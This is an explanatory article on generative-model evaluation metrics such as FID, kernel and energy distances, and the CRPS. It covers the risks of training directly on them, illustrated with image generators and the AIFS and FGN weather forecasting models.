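# Training on a Distribution-Comparison Metric, and the Risks of Optimising Against It

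## What is a distribution-comparison metric, and why was it used only for evaluation?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or past weather, and then produces new items of the same kind. It starts from random numbers, so it can produce any number of different items. The distribution of its outputs is how often it produces each kind of item, such as a dog, a red car, or a dog beside a red car. Training aims to bring this distribution close to the one the examples came from. A distribution-comparison metric is a number that measures how far a set of generated samples, as a whole, is from a set of reference samples, which are usually real.

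For nearly a decade, researchers used distribution-comparison metrics mainly to rank models they had already trained. Since 2025, several groups have also used them in training, so that the model learns by lowering the metric directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard metric for images. The resulting generators scored better than real photographs, but human judges still preferred the photographs.

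### Comparing whole sets of outputs

A person, or a second program that scores images, can look at a generator's pictures one at a time and check whether each is sharp and whether the dog has four legs, but can't tell this way whether the pictures are varied enough. Suppose a model trained on photographs of every breed of dog produces nearly the same excellent portrait of a spaniel whatever random numbers it starts from. Every picture would pass, and the fault would show only when someone compared a few hundred of them.

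A mode is a distinct kind of output in the data (here, a breed). Mode coverage is how many of the modes a model produces, and mode collapse is when a model produces only a few, as the spaniel model does. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) described the problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. A collapsed GAN still produces meaningful samples, but they are a handful of prototypes that lack most of the variety in the real data.

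Comparing the two sets pixel by pixel would not help much, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel without changing anything that matters. The usual metrics therefore begin with an encoder, a trained network that turns an image or a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Images with similar content tend to lie close together in the space of these vectors, called the feature space. For images, the usual encoder has been Inception-v3, which was trained to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories and produces 2,048 numbers per image. Any metric built this way is limited by its encoder, because it cannot distinguish between two images that have the same vector.

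### The Fréchet distance

FID comes from the same 2017 paper. Heusel and colleagues started from a fact about probability: two distributions are equal exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Checking a whole family is impractical, so they kept the two simplest kinds of average, the mean and the covariance of the Inception features. The mean locates the cloud of vectors. The covariance describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction, and which features vary together. They then treated each cloud as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a covariance fix completely, and took the Fréchet distance (FD) between the two Gaussians:

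$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance, the subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With Inception-v3 as the encoder, this is FID, and lower values are better.

The formula is easier to follow in one dimension, where each image has a single feature and the covariance matrix is just a variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The first term is 0.5² = 0.25. The variances are 1 and 0.25, and the square root of their product is 0.5, so the second term is 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total is FD = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, with equal contributions from the generated data's incorrect mean and its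 lack of variety.

If the generator collapses completely, so that every output is 0, the most typical real value, the first term is zero but the second is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The distance is twice what it was for the sloppier, more varied generator. A per-sample score would miss the collapse, because each output is fine when judged alone.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces and, in another test, by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage grew, whereas the Inception Score, an earlier measure that does not use real images, fluctuated or even moved in the wrong direction. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) lists later versions for video, audio and protein structures, each with an encoder suited to the material.

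### Ratios across six encoders

A raw Fréchet distance means little on its own because its scale depends on the encoder, and values from two encoders can differ by orders of magnitude. Researchers conventionally measure ImageNet generators against the training photographs. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test on 50,000 held-back validation photographs, they got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score better, at about 1.5 or less, which taken literally means that their images are more like the training photographs than other real photographs are.

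Their answer was to use the validation photographs as the unit. For an encoder φ, with generated images G, training images T and validation images V, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\varphi}(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\varphi}(G, T)}{\mathrm{FD}_{\varphi}(V, T)}$$

and FDr6 is the plain average of this ratio over six encoders:

$$\mathrm{FDr}^6(G) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \mathrm{FDr}_{\varphi_i}(G)$$

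Real validation images score 1 by construction. The six models are Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt-v2, both convolutional networks; DINOv2 and MAE, trained on images without labels; and SigLIP2 and CLIP, trained on images paired with text.

For example, the smallest version of pixel-MeanFlow has an FID of 3.31 before any training on the metric. This gives an Inception ratio of 1.98, which means its images are about twice as far from the training set as real photographs are. The other ratios are 1.93 for ConvNeXt-v2, 10.13 for DINOv2, 13.81 for MAE, 23.30 for CLIP and 31.03 for SigLIP2, and the average of all six, FDr6, is 13.70. CLIP and SigLIP2 contribute about two thirds of the total, so a change in FDr6 can come mostly from those two encoders. Yang and colleagues caution that the value depends on which encoders are included and still relies on means and covariances, and they do not offer it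 as a replacement for human evaluation.

### What other metrics measure

Generators with different faults can have the same FD. In the one-dimensional example, a generator with the correct mean but a standard deviation of 0.29 also has an FD of about 0.5, as does one with the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.71. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) criticised FID for this and proposed splitting the score in two. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that became standard. In this version, precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall is the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. The spaniel model has high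 precision but almost no recall.

The same paper shows why the split matters. The researchers compared several set-ups of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One produced high-quality faces with limited variety, and another produced varied faces, nearly all of them visibly broken. Their FIDs were almost equal, though it is hard to think of a use for which the two would be equally good. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) later applied the two measures to language models.

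Kernel distances avoid the Gaussian assumption. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap, over a family of well-behaved functions, between a function's average on one set and its average on the other. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD between Inception features, with a polynomial formula for the similarity of two vectors. For text, MAUVE uses a language model to turn each passage into a vector, then measures how far the distribution of machine-written passages is from that of human-written ones. The Vendi score needs no reference set. It is an effective count of the distinct items in a collection, based on how similar the items are to one another. Because it measures only diversity, a model can score well on it even if its outputs don't resemble real data.

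These metrics also differ in whether the best possible score guarantees that the distributions match. Statisticians call this guarantee strict propriety when they discuss scores for forecasts. FD lacks it because two quite different distributions can have the same mean and covariance.

### Why the metric stayed out of training

The same formula can serve as both an evaluation metric and a training loss. Researchers compute a metric occasionally, on a model whose parameters are fixed, to evaluate the model. A loss is the quantity that the training algorithm tries to reduce. At every step, the algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of data, then computes its gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Training may take hundreds of thousands of these steps, so a loss has to be quick to compute and informative even on a small batch.

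FID fails on both counts. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about four million entries, and estimating it takes far more than 2,048 images. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues found in *Rethinking FID* that a reliable value needs more than 20,000 images; standard practice is 50,000. Smaller samples distort the value, and because the distortion varies from model to model, the sample size alone can change which of two models scores better. A typical training batch holds between 64 and 1,024 images, whereas using FID directly as a loss would mean generating 50,000 images for each step and tracing gradients back through all of them. Yang and colleagues think this fully explains why FID was used only for evaluation. They point out that every term in the formula is differentiable and call the separation "a matter of practicality rather than principle". They avoided the problem by using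 each small batch to update running statistics over a much larger population.

A second worry, missing from that account, appears in older work on MMD. Researchers trained generators on MMD with a fixed kernel as early as 2015, so the rule against training on a comparison metric was never absolute. Bińkowski and colleagues, reviewing those attempts, warned that "fixed representations can easily be tricked", and compared the danger to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gives absurd answers. They chose KID's kernel partly so that the metric would not correlate with the objective their own models trained on, which would have made it a less reliable test.

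This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who has a goal but can measure only a proxy that has tracked it so far. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising the proxy breaks the statistical relationship between the two. Here the goal is a generator whose images match real ones in quality and variety, and the proxy is FID. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this case Fréchet hacking.

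### Selection already optimises the metric

FID shaped how models were built even when it was not part of the loss. Heusel and colleagues looked for a falling FID when choosing learning rates, and stopped training when the FID of their best models no longer fell (for text, they used a different distance). Bińkowski and colleagues used KID to adjust the learning rate automatically during training. By 2019, FID had become the de facto test of new techniques, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed. Lee and Kim make the same point about architectures, hyperparameters and samplers (the procedures that turn a trained network's predictions into finished images). Researchers try several options, keep the one with the lowest score and publish it, and the next group starts from there. This repeated selection pushes FID down year after year without using its gradient.

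Selection of this kind also has drawbacks. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that StyleGAN's FID often varied by as much as 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations. The common practice was to save snapshots at intervals and keep the one with the best FID, so the choice was partly luck. They also noticed that papers reporting an optimised FID almost always showed images from a different configuration, which produced better-looking images with less variety and often a worse FID, so the researchers apparently did not quite trust FID as a basis for selection.

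Researchers had reason not to train on FID, because it can disagree with human raters. Jayasumana and colleagues took Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture over a series of steps, and compared the full process with a version they cut short. Human raters preferred the full version's image in 92.5% of comparisons, across more than 1,600 prompts, yet the truncated version had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40 (lower is better). A developer who used FID to choose the number of steps would have shipped the worse model, even without training on the metric.

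Still, selection is a weak form of optimisation. Picking the best of 64 snapshots provides six bits of information about what lowers the score, and all 64 came from training on some other objective, which limits how strange the chosen snapshot can be. Optimising with a gradient is far stronger. One of the smaller generators that Yang and colleagues trained has 118 million parameters, and every step on the Fréchet loss can move all of them in whatever direction lowers the distance, including directions that no developer comparing snapshots would have found.

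## When does a lower score guarantee a better match?

Gradient training adjusts a model to lower its score, so the outcome depends on which distributions have the lowest score. If only the real distribution does, a model that reaches the minimum has matched it. If other distributions score equally well, training can end at any of them, and the mismatch won't be visible in the score. Statisticians worked out how to tell these cases apart long before generative models existed, because weather forecasters needed a way to do so.

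### Scores that reward honesty

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier worried that a grading scheme could tempt forecasters to announce whatever probability earned the best grade instead of the one they believed.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The score is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, and lower is better. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 100% has an expected score of only 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the forecaster can expect a better score by exaggerating. Squaring the difference, as Brier proposed, removes this incentive. The expected score for 70% is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest of any forecast, while the expected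 score for 100% is still 0.30.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a standard journal article in 2007, set out the general theory. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution F when y then happens. If outcomes really follow the distribution G, the score is proper when

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\qquad\text{for every } F \text{ and } G$$

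This inequality means that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The score is strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if F = G, so every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

A score that is proper but not strictly proper gives only a weak guarantee. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 10 °C or 20 °C with equal chance, and the penalty is the squared error of the forecast's mean. The honest forecast has a mean of 15 °C and an expected penalty of 25. A forecast that is certain of 15 °C has the same expected penalty, even though 15 °C will not occur. The score is proper because no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because every forecast with the right mean does equally well.

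The theory applies to generative models, with the model's distribution as the forecast and the real examples as the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery recommended strictly proper scores as loss functions for fitting models. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows that minimising the total score on the data is the same as choosing the parameters that bring the model closest to the data, as measured by the distance associated with that score.

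Ordinary training often minimises a strictly proper score already. This is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability (or probability density) that the model gave to what actually happened. Its expected value exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two are equal. A language model is first trained to minimise this score, with the next word or word fragment as the outcome. Anyone who replaces likelihood training with a comparison metric therefore gives up a strictly proper score, and it is fair to ask what they gain.

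The logarithmic score requires the model to compute the probability of a given output. A generator that turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass usually can't do that, but it can produce any number of samples, which is all a comparison metric needs from it.

### A Fréchet distance of zero

FID is not strictly proper, because different distributions with the same mean and covariance are at distance zero. Chen (2026) states in *What FID Hides* that for any distribution P of feature vectors that has finite variances and is not concentrated at a single point, there is a different distribution Q with the same mean and covariance. Any distance that depends only on the mean and covariance, and is zero when they agree, is therefore zero between P and Q.

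The proof has two cases. If P is not Gaussian, Q can be the Gaussian with P's mean and covariance. If P is Gaussian, a sample from Q can be generated by starting at P's mean and moving one standard deviation along each of P's principal axes, with a separate fair coin toss deciding the direction on each axis. This Q has the same mean and covariance as P, but it differs from P because it has only finitely many possible values.

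With a single feature, this second construction compares a variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability to a standard normal distribution. The two distributions look very different, since the variable takes only two values and is never 0, where the normal is densest. But both have mean 0 and variance 1, so FD = 0.

KID does no better here. Its similarity formula, or kernel, is a polynomial of degree three. With one feature it is

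$$k(x,y) = (1+xy)^3 = 1+3xy+3x^2y^2+x^3y^3$$

and the squared distance comes to three times the squared difference in means, plus three times the squared difference in average squares, plus the squared difference in average cubes. The average cube is 0 for both distributions, by symmetry, so the total is 0. The two first differ at the fourth power, whose average is 1 for the coin toss and 3 for the normal. Raising the kernel's degree to four would give a squared distance of (3 − 1)² = 4, though other pairs of distributions agree up to the fourth power too, and so on for any fixed degree.

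This would matter less if image features were roughly Gaussian, as the formula assumes. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard normality tests on the Inception features of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected normality with p-values of practically zero. This is to be expected, since a network trained to sort images into categories should produce features that form many separate clusters. The Fréchet distance as originally defined applies to any two distributions and is zero only when they are equal, but it has no convenient formula in general. When researchers use the Gaussian formula instead, a score of zero no longer guarantees that the distributions are equal.

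More data does not help FID distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance. Chen showed this with the Inception features of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by building an artificial two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real features. With 2,000 samples in each set, the FID between real and artificial features was 24.5, against 24.3 between two sets of real ones. With 25,000 samples, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. A statistical test designed to detect differences between distributions distinguished the artificial features from the real ones in all 20 trials at the smaller sample size. Chen also made images of visual noise that had a better FID than real photographs, so the problem can occur with actual images.

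### Kernel and energy distances

Some sample-based distances do have the guarantee. The MMD, the family to which KID belongs, can be written in terms of similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

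Whether an MMD of zero guarantees that two distributions are identical depends on the kernel. A kernel with this guarantee is called characteristic. The degree-three polynomial kernel is not characteristic, as the coin toss shows, but the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is. The similarity it assigns to two points falls with the distance between them, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Its series expansion has terms of every degree, so matching a finite list of averages does not guarantee an MMD of zero.

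Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrated the difference by comparing a reference two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that they moved steadily apart. They shrank the four Gaussians as they moved them, to keep the mixture's overall mean and covariance the same. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0 through all seven stages, even when the mixture had split into four separate clusters. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which they scale up for readability, rose from 0 to 244.9.

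The energy distance replaces similarity with plain distance and so reverses the signs:

$$D(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

The energy distance is also zero only for identical distributions, provided that average distances are finite, and it has no bandwidth to choose. In the coin toss example, a toss and a standard normal draw are on average about 1.167 apart. Two coin tosses are 0 apart half the time and 2 apart half the time, which averages to 1. Two normal draws are on average 2/√π ≈ 1.128 apart. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1.167 − 1 − 1.128 ≈ 0.205, whereas FD and the degree-three kernel distance were both zero.

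None of this recovers information that the encoder has discarded. Suppose an encoder squares each number, so +1 and −1 both have the feature 1. If the real data are +1 or −1 with equal chance, a generator that produces only +1 misses half the modes, yet its features match the real features exactly. Every distance between the two sets of features is therefore zero, whatever the kernel. An image encoder keeps much more information, but a characteristic kernel can still guarantee only that the features have the right distribution.

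### Weather models trained on their verification score

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test of the theory because the score applies directly to temperature, wind and pressure, without an encoder. Forecasters have also long checked scores against the weather that followed.

Modern weather services publish ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period. Each forecast, called a member, is one possible course of the weather, and the spread among members expresses the uncertainty. A standard measure of an ensemble's quality is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast distribution F and an observed value y,

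$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

In the integral, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than z, and the indicator function steps from 0 to 1 at the observation. The second form is easier to use with an ensemble. X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, so the first term penalises members for being far from the observation, and the second rewards them for being far from one another. Without the second term, the best strategy would be to set every member to the median of the expected outcomes.

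*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the CRPS to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and confirms that it is strictly proper. For a single variable, the expected CRPS of a forecast exceeds its minimum by exactly half the energy distance between the forecast and the truth. If the truth were the standard normal, someone who forecast the coin toss would score 0.667 on average, while someone who forecast the standard normal would score 0.564. The gap of about 0.102 is half the energy distance between the two distributions, which is 0.205.

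A strictly proper score is especially useful for weather forecasting because the atmosphere never repeats. Each starting state has only one observed outcome, so nobody can collect 50,000 samples of what might have followed. But over decades of archived weather, the average CRPS is still lowest for a model that gives the right distribution each time.

Earlier machine-learning models used mean squared error, which has the same weakness as the 15 °C forecast. The forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes, and the average of many possible storms is a smooth field with no storm in it. A sharp storm predicted in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm was missed and once where the model put it, so training favours blurred forecasts. Ensembles of such models also tended to have too little spread.

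*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model has 229 million parameters and forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. For each ensemble member and step, it draws fresh random numbers across its internal grid. A small network processes this noise and uses it to adjust the model's internal signals, so the model learns what kinds of variation the noise should produce. In training, the researchers ran two or four members from the same starting state, scored them against archived weather with a version of the CRPS, and adjusted the parameters. Later in training, they ran the model on its own output for up to 72 hours of forecast time.

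The researchers then compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was 5–20% better for most variables above the surface, but worse in the stratosphere. Its forecasts did not blur, even ten days ahead. Its spread was too large for some variables outside the tropics, which the researchers attributed mainly to the starting states. ECMWF adds extra perturbations to these states to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread, but AIFS-CRPS has smaller errors and probably doesn't need them.

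The model became operational as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025, with 51 members running alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, reported improvements of up to 25% over a full year of forecasts, but also several faults. The physics-based ensemble still forecast wind speed near the ground better. AIFS ENS tended to forecast traces of rain in deserts and occasionally produced false cold spells in places such as the Red Sea. When Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025, both systems underestimated the heaviest rain, AIFS ENS by more. Its coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, is a likely reason.

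Google DeepMind took the same approach with functional generative networks (FGN), introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025). FGN consists of four separately trained models with about 180 million parameters each. In each six-hour step, a single vector of 32 random numbers supplies all the randomness and affects the whole globe at once. The training loss is the CRPS computed from two ensemble members, averaged over locations, altitudes and variables.

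The researchers compared FGN with GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier ensemble model and the best available at the time. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it in many passes. On forecasts for 2023, FGN's CRPS was lower than GenCast's in 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and 6.5% lower on average. FGN was eight times faster because it needs only one pass per step. For tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead, its average track was about as accurate as GenCast's was with one day less lead time. Part of that gain came from FGN's shorter time steps, which suit the software that traces the cyclones. In June 2025 Google DeepMind was publishing cyclone forecasts from an experimental extension of FGN on its Weather Lab website.

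These results are good evidence that training on the evaluation score can work. The models also improved on measures other than the CRPS, including the accuracy of the ensemble average and, for FGN, decisions about extreme wind. Still, both teams trained on an incomplete approximation to the strictly proper score.

### The loophole in the fair score

An ensemble has a finite number of members, so the averages in the CRPS have to come from a sample. With M members x₁ to x_M, the direct estimate is

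$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The second sum includes each member's distance to itself, which is always zero, and these zeros make the spread look smaller than it is. With two members they make up half the pairs, so the reward for spread is only half what it should be, and a model trained this way would learn to be overconfident. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by dividing by the number of genuine pairs:

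$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

Averaged over many draws of independent members, the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the model's full distribution, even when each draw has only two members (M = 2). Training can therefore use small ensembles, which keeps the compute manageable.

But the score has a flaw on a single draw. Suppose every member except the last equals the observation, and the last is wrong by an amount e. The first term is |e|/M, because only one member has any error. In the second sum, the wrong member is at distance |e| from each of the M − 1 others, and each pair appears twice, which gives 2(M − 1)|e|. Dividing by 2M(M − 1) leaves |e|/M. The two terms cancel, so the score is zero whether the last member is wrong by one degree or a hundred. The gradient with respect to that member is also zero, so training does not correct it.

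With two members, x₁ and x₂, the fair CRPS is ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|), which is zero whenever the observation y lies anywhere between them. Forecasts of −1,000 °C and +1,000 °C would therefore get a perfect score if the observed temperature were 15 °C.

A model can't rely on its two members landing on opposite sides of the truth, because they are independent draws from one distribution. If half its forecasts are −1,000 °C and half are +1,000 °C, both members will land on the same side half the time, with a penalty of about 1,000. Rare errors are penalised less. If a model is exactly right nine times in ten and 20 degrees too warm otherwise, its average absolute error is 2 degrees, but its expected fair CRPS is only 0.2. The whole penalty comes from the 1% of pairs in which both members are wrong, while the 18% with one wrong member incur no penalty. The fair CRPS is still strictly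 proper on average, but it provides no correction on many of the individual draws from which a model learns.

Lang and colleagues were concerned about exact ties in particular. Models train with low-precision numbers to save memory and time, and rounding makes it more likely that members will coincide with the observation. Their repair, the "almost fair" CRPS, is a weighted average of the two versions:

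$$\mathrm{afCRPS}_\alpha=\alpha\,\mathrm{fCRPS}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CRPS}$$

They set α to 0.95. In the problem case the fair part contributes nothing and the ordinary CRPS is |e|/M², so the almost fair score is 0.05|e|/M². For two members that is |e|/80, so an error of 20 degrees adds a quarter of a degree to the score. This penalty is small, but it grows with the error, so training now moves the outlying member back towards the observation. It also brings back a little of the original bias towards overconfidence.

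It is less clear how much the repair matters in practice. Alet and colleagues used the fair CRPS with two members and no repair, and FGN's spread matched its errors closely at all lead times.

### What a score on single locations misses

Both models compute the CRPS separately at each location and average the results, so the guarantee covers only the distribution at each location. The score is strictly proper for the distribution of temperature in Paris and for the distribution in Lyon, but it doesn't measure how the two temperatures vary together.

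Suppose two neighbouring valleys drain into the same river, and on a given day either both will flood or neither will, with equal chance. A model that tosses a separate coin for each valley gives the correct 50% chance of flooding in each, so it gets a perfect score when the score checks each valley separately. But a town downstream needs to know the chance that both will flood, which the model puts at 25% when it is actually 50%.

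*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score optimisation* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) isolates the problem with sine waves. The target was a wave of fixed height and wavelength with a random starting point, and each forecast was an ensemble of eight such waves, whose wavelength could differ from the target's. At any one location, a wave with a random starting point has the same distribution of values whatever its wavelength, so the location-by-location score over 4,000 repetitions was the same for forecasts with the right wavelength and the wrong one.

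Their remedy was to score several spatial scales separately. They smoothed each field to get its large-scale pattern, subtracted this from the original to get the fine detail, then applied the score to each part and added the results. With three scales, the score was lowest at the correct wavelength in the sine-wave test. They then retrained AIFS-CRPS with two scales. Its ordinary skill scores didn't change, but the fine detail in its forecasts became more realistic. The improvement was most visible in maps of geopotential height (the altitude at which the air reaches a given pressure), where the original model's contours were wobbly. Some excess variation remained at the smallest scales.

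Skill scores were unchanged between ECMWF's model with a visible defect and the version without it, and the score used to train the first model could not distinguish between the two. The original team had already met a related problem in early tests, when spurious fine detail built up as forecasts ran further ahead. They suppressed it by coarsening part of the model's input at every step. In the second version of AIFS ENS, which went into operation on 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced the almost fair loss with the multi-scale one and dropped the coarsening step. That suggests the better loss had made the workaround unnecessary. AIFS ENS remains ECMWF's operational AI ensemble for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which announced in December that a six-week version, trained with the same approach, had begun experimental forecasts.

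FGN is harder to explain, because it learned how locations vary together even though its loss didn't require it. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on forecasts averaged over regions, which depend on how neighbouring locations vary together. It was 4.8% better on wind speed, which combines two variables that the loss scores separately. Size isn't the main reason for FGN's lead, since a stripped-down version with a single, smaller model still beat GenCast almost everywhere.

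Alet and colleagues think the 32 random numbers explain the good spatial structure. One step of the forecast contains 87 million values, and the model can vary them only through these 32 numbers, so it can't vary each location independently. The easiest way to get every location right may then be to learn the real patterns that connect them. They describe this as speculation and point out that nothing guarantees it. If they are right, the good spatial structure comes from the design of the network, and training a different network on the same score could produce something much worse.

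### Finite data, limited models and imperfect training

Even for a strictly proper score, the guarantee applies only to the expected score, which is the average over unlimited data. On a finite set of examples, a distribution that simply reproduces those examples can have the lowest total score, so a large enough model can improve its score by memorising them. Alet and colleagues halved the weight of the geopotential variables in FGN's loss partly because larger models had begun to overfit.

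With finite samples, artificial data can get a lower FID than real images. In Chen's experiments, the FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 features, with 2,500 images per set, was 19.5. Chen then adjusted an artificial two-cluster set to have exactly the mean and covariance of the reference sample, and its FID was 0.003. The real images scored higher because two real samples always differ a little by chance.

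A characteristic kernel can also miss a difference when the sample is finite. In another test, Chen took a set of real features, replaced a growing share of them with slightly altered copies of others in the set, and then restored the mean and covariance. This imitates a generator that repeats itself. FID, KID and a test based on a Gaussian kernel all hardly responded. The kernel's bandwidth was the median distance between points, which is a common choice. With a bandwidth about a sixth as wide, the test's result had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 with the share of copies. Both Gaussian kernels are characteristic, so either would have revealed the difference with unlimited data.

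When a model can't reproduce the real distribution, the best fit can depend on the score. Suppose that the real data are the coin toss again, +1 or −1, but the model can produce only normal distributions. Fitting by likelihood or FD gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which has the correct spread. The energy distance, which is strictly proper while FD is not, is lowest at a standard deviation of 1.20, where its value is 0.190, compared with 0.205 at the correct spread. The lower score therefore comes with a worse match in spread. Strict propriety doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the minimum over all distributions. If two models both fall short of the real distribution, a lower score means only that one is closer as measured by that score.

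Weights have a similar effect. A model with unlimited capacity would minimise the CRPS at every altitude, whatever each altitude's weight in the total, but real models have to make trade-offs. In the finer-grained version of AIFS-CRPS, the weight was proportional to air pressure, so an error at 100 hPa, roughly 16 km up, counted for a tenth as much as one near the ground. Above about that height, the model was worse than the physics-based system, and the gap was larger than for a coarser version whose weights had a minimum of 0.2. FGN's most visible flaw, a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the model's internal grid, also tended to appear in variables with small weights, such as humidity at high altitude.

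Finally, training may not find the minimum that the model could reach. One training run during FGN's development produced a model whose forecasts sometimes became unstable as they ran forward. This run differed from the others only in its random seed. The researchers discovered the fault by checking how much variation the forecasts contained at each spatial scale, which the loss doesn't measure, and retrained the model with a new seed.

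## How can a score over 50,000 samples steer a training step?

The weather models could train on their score in small batches because the CRPS is an average over individual forecasts, and two ensemble members are enough for an unbiased estimate of each term. The Fréchet distance depends on the mean and covariance of the whole population of images, so it is not defined for a single image. But it does have a gradient, which shows how to change each generated image to reduce the distance.

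### The gradient of the Fréchet distance

Training on FD takes two derivatives, one for the generated mean and one for the generated covariance. Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, use both:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial \mu_g}=2(\mu_g-\mu_r),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial \Sigma_g}=I-B,\qquad B=\Sigma_r^{1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\bigr)^{-1/2}\Sigma_r^{1/2}$$

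B describes how much the generated features would have to stretch or shrink in each direction to match the real covariance. It equals the identity matrix, I, only when the two covariances are equal.

With a single feature, B is σ_r/σ_g, the ratio of the real standard deviation to the generated one. This can be checked by differentiating FD, which is (μ_g − μ_r)² + v_r + v_g − 2√(v_r v_g), where v is variance. The derivative with respect to v_g is 1 − √(v_r/v_g), or 1 − σ_r/σ_g. If the generator has too little spread, the ratio is above 1 and the derivative is negative, so gradient descent lowers FD by pushing the samples apart. If the generator has too much spread, the derivative is positive and the samples move together.

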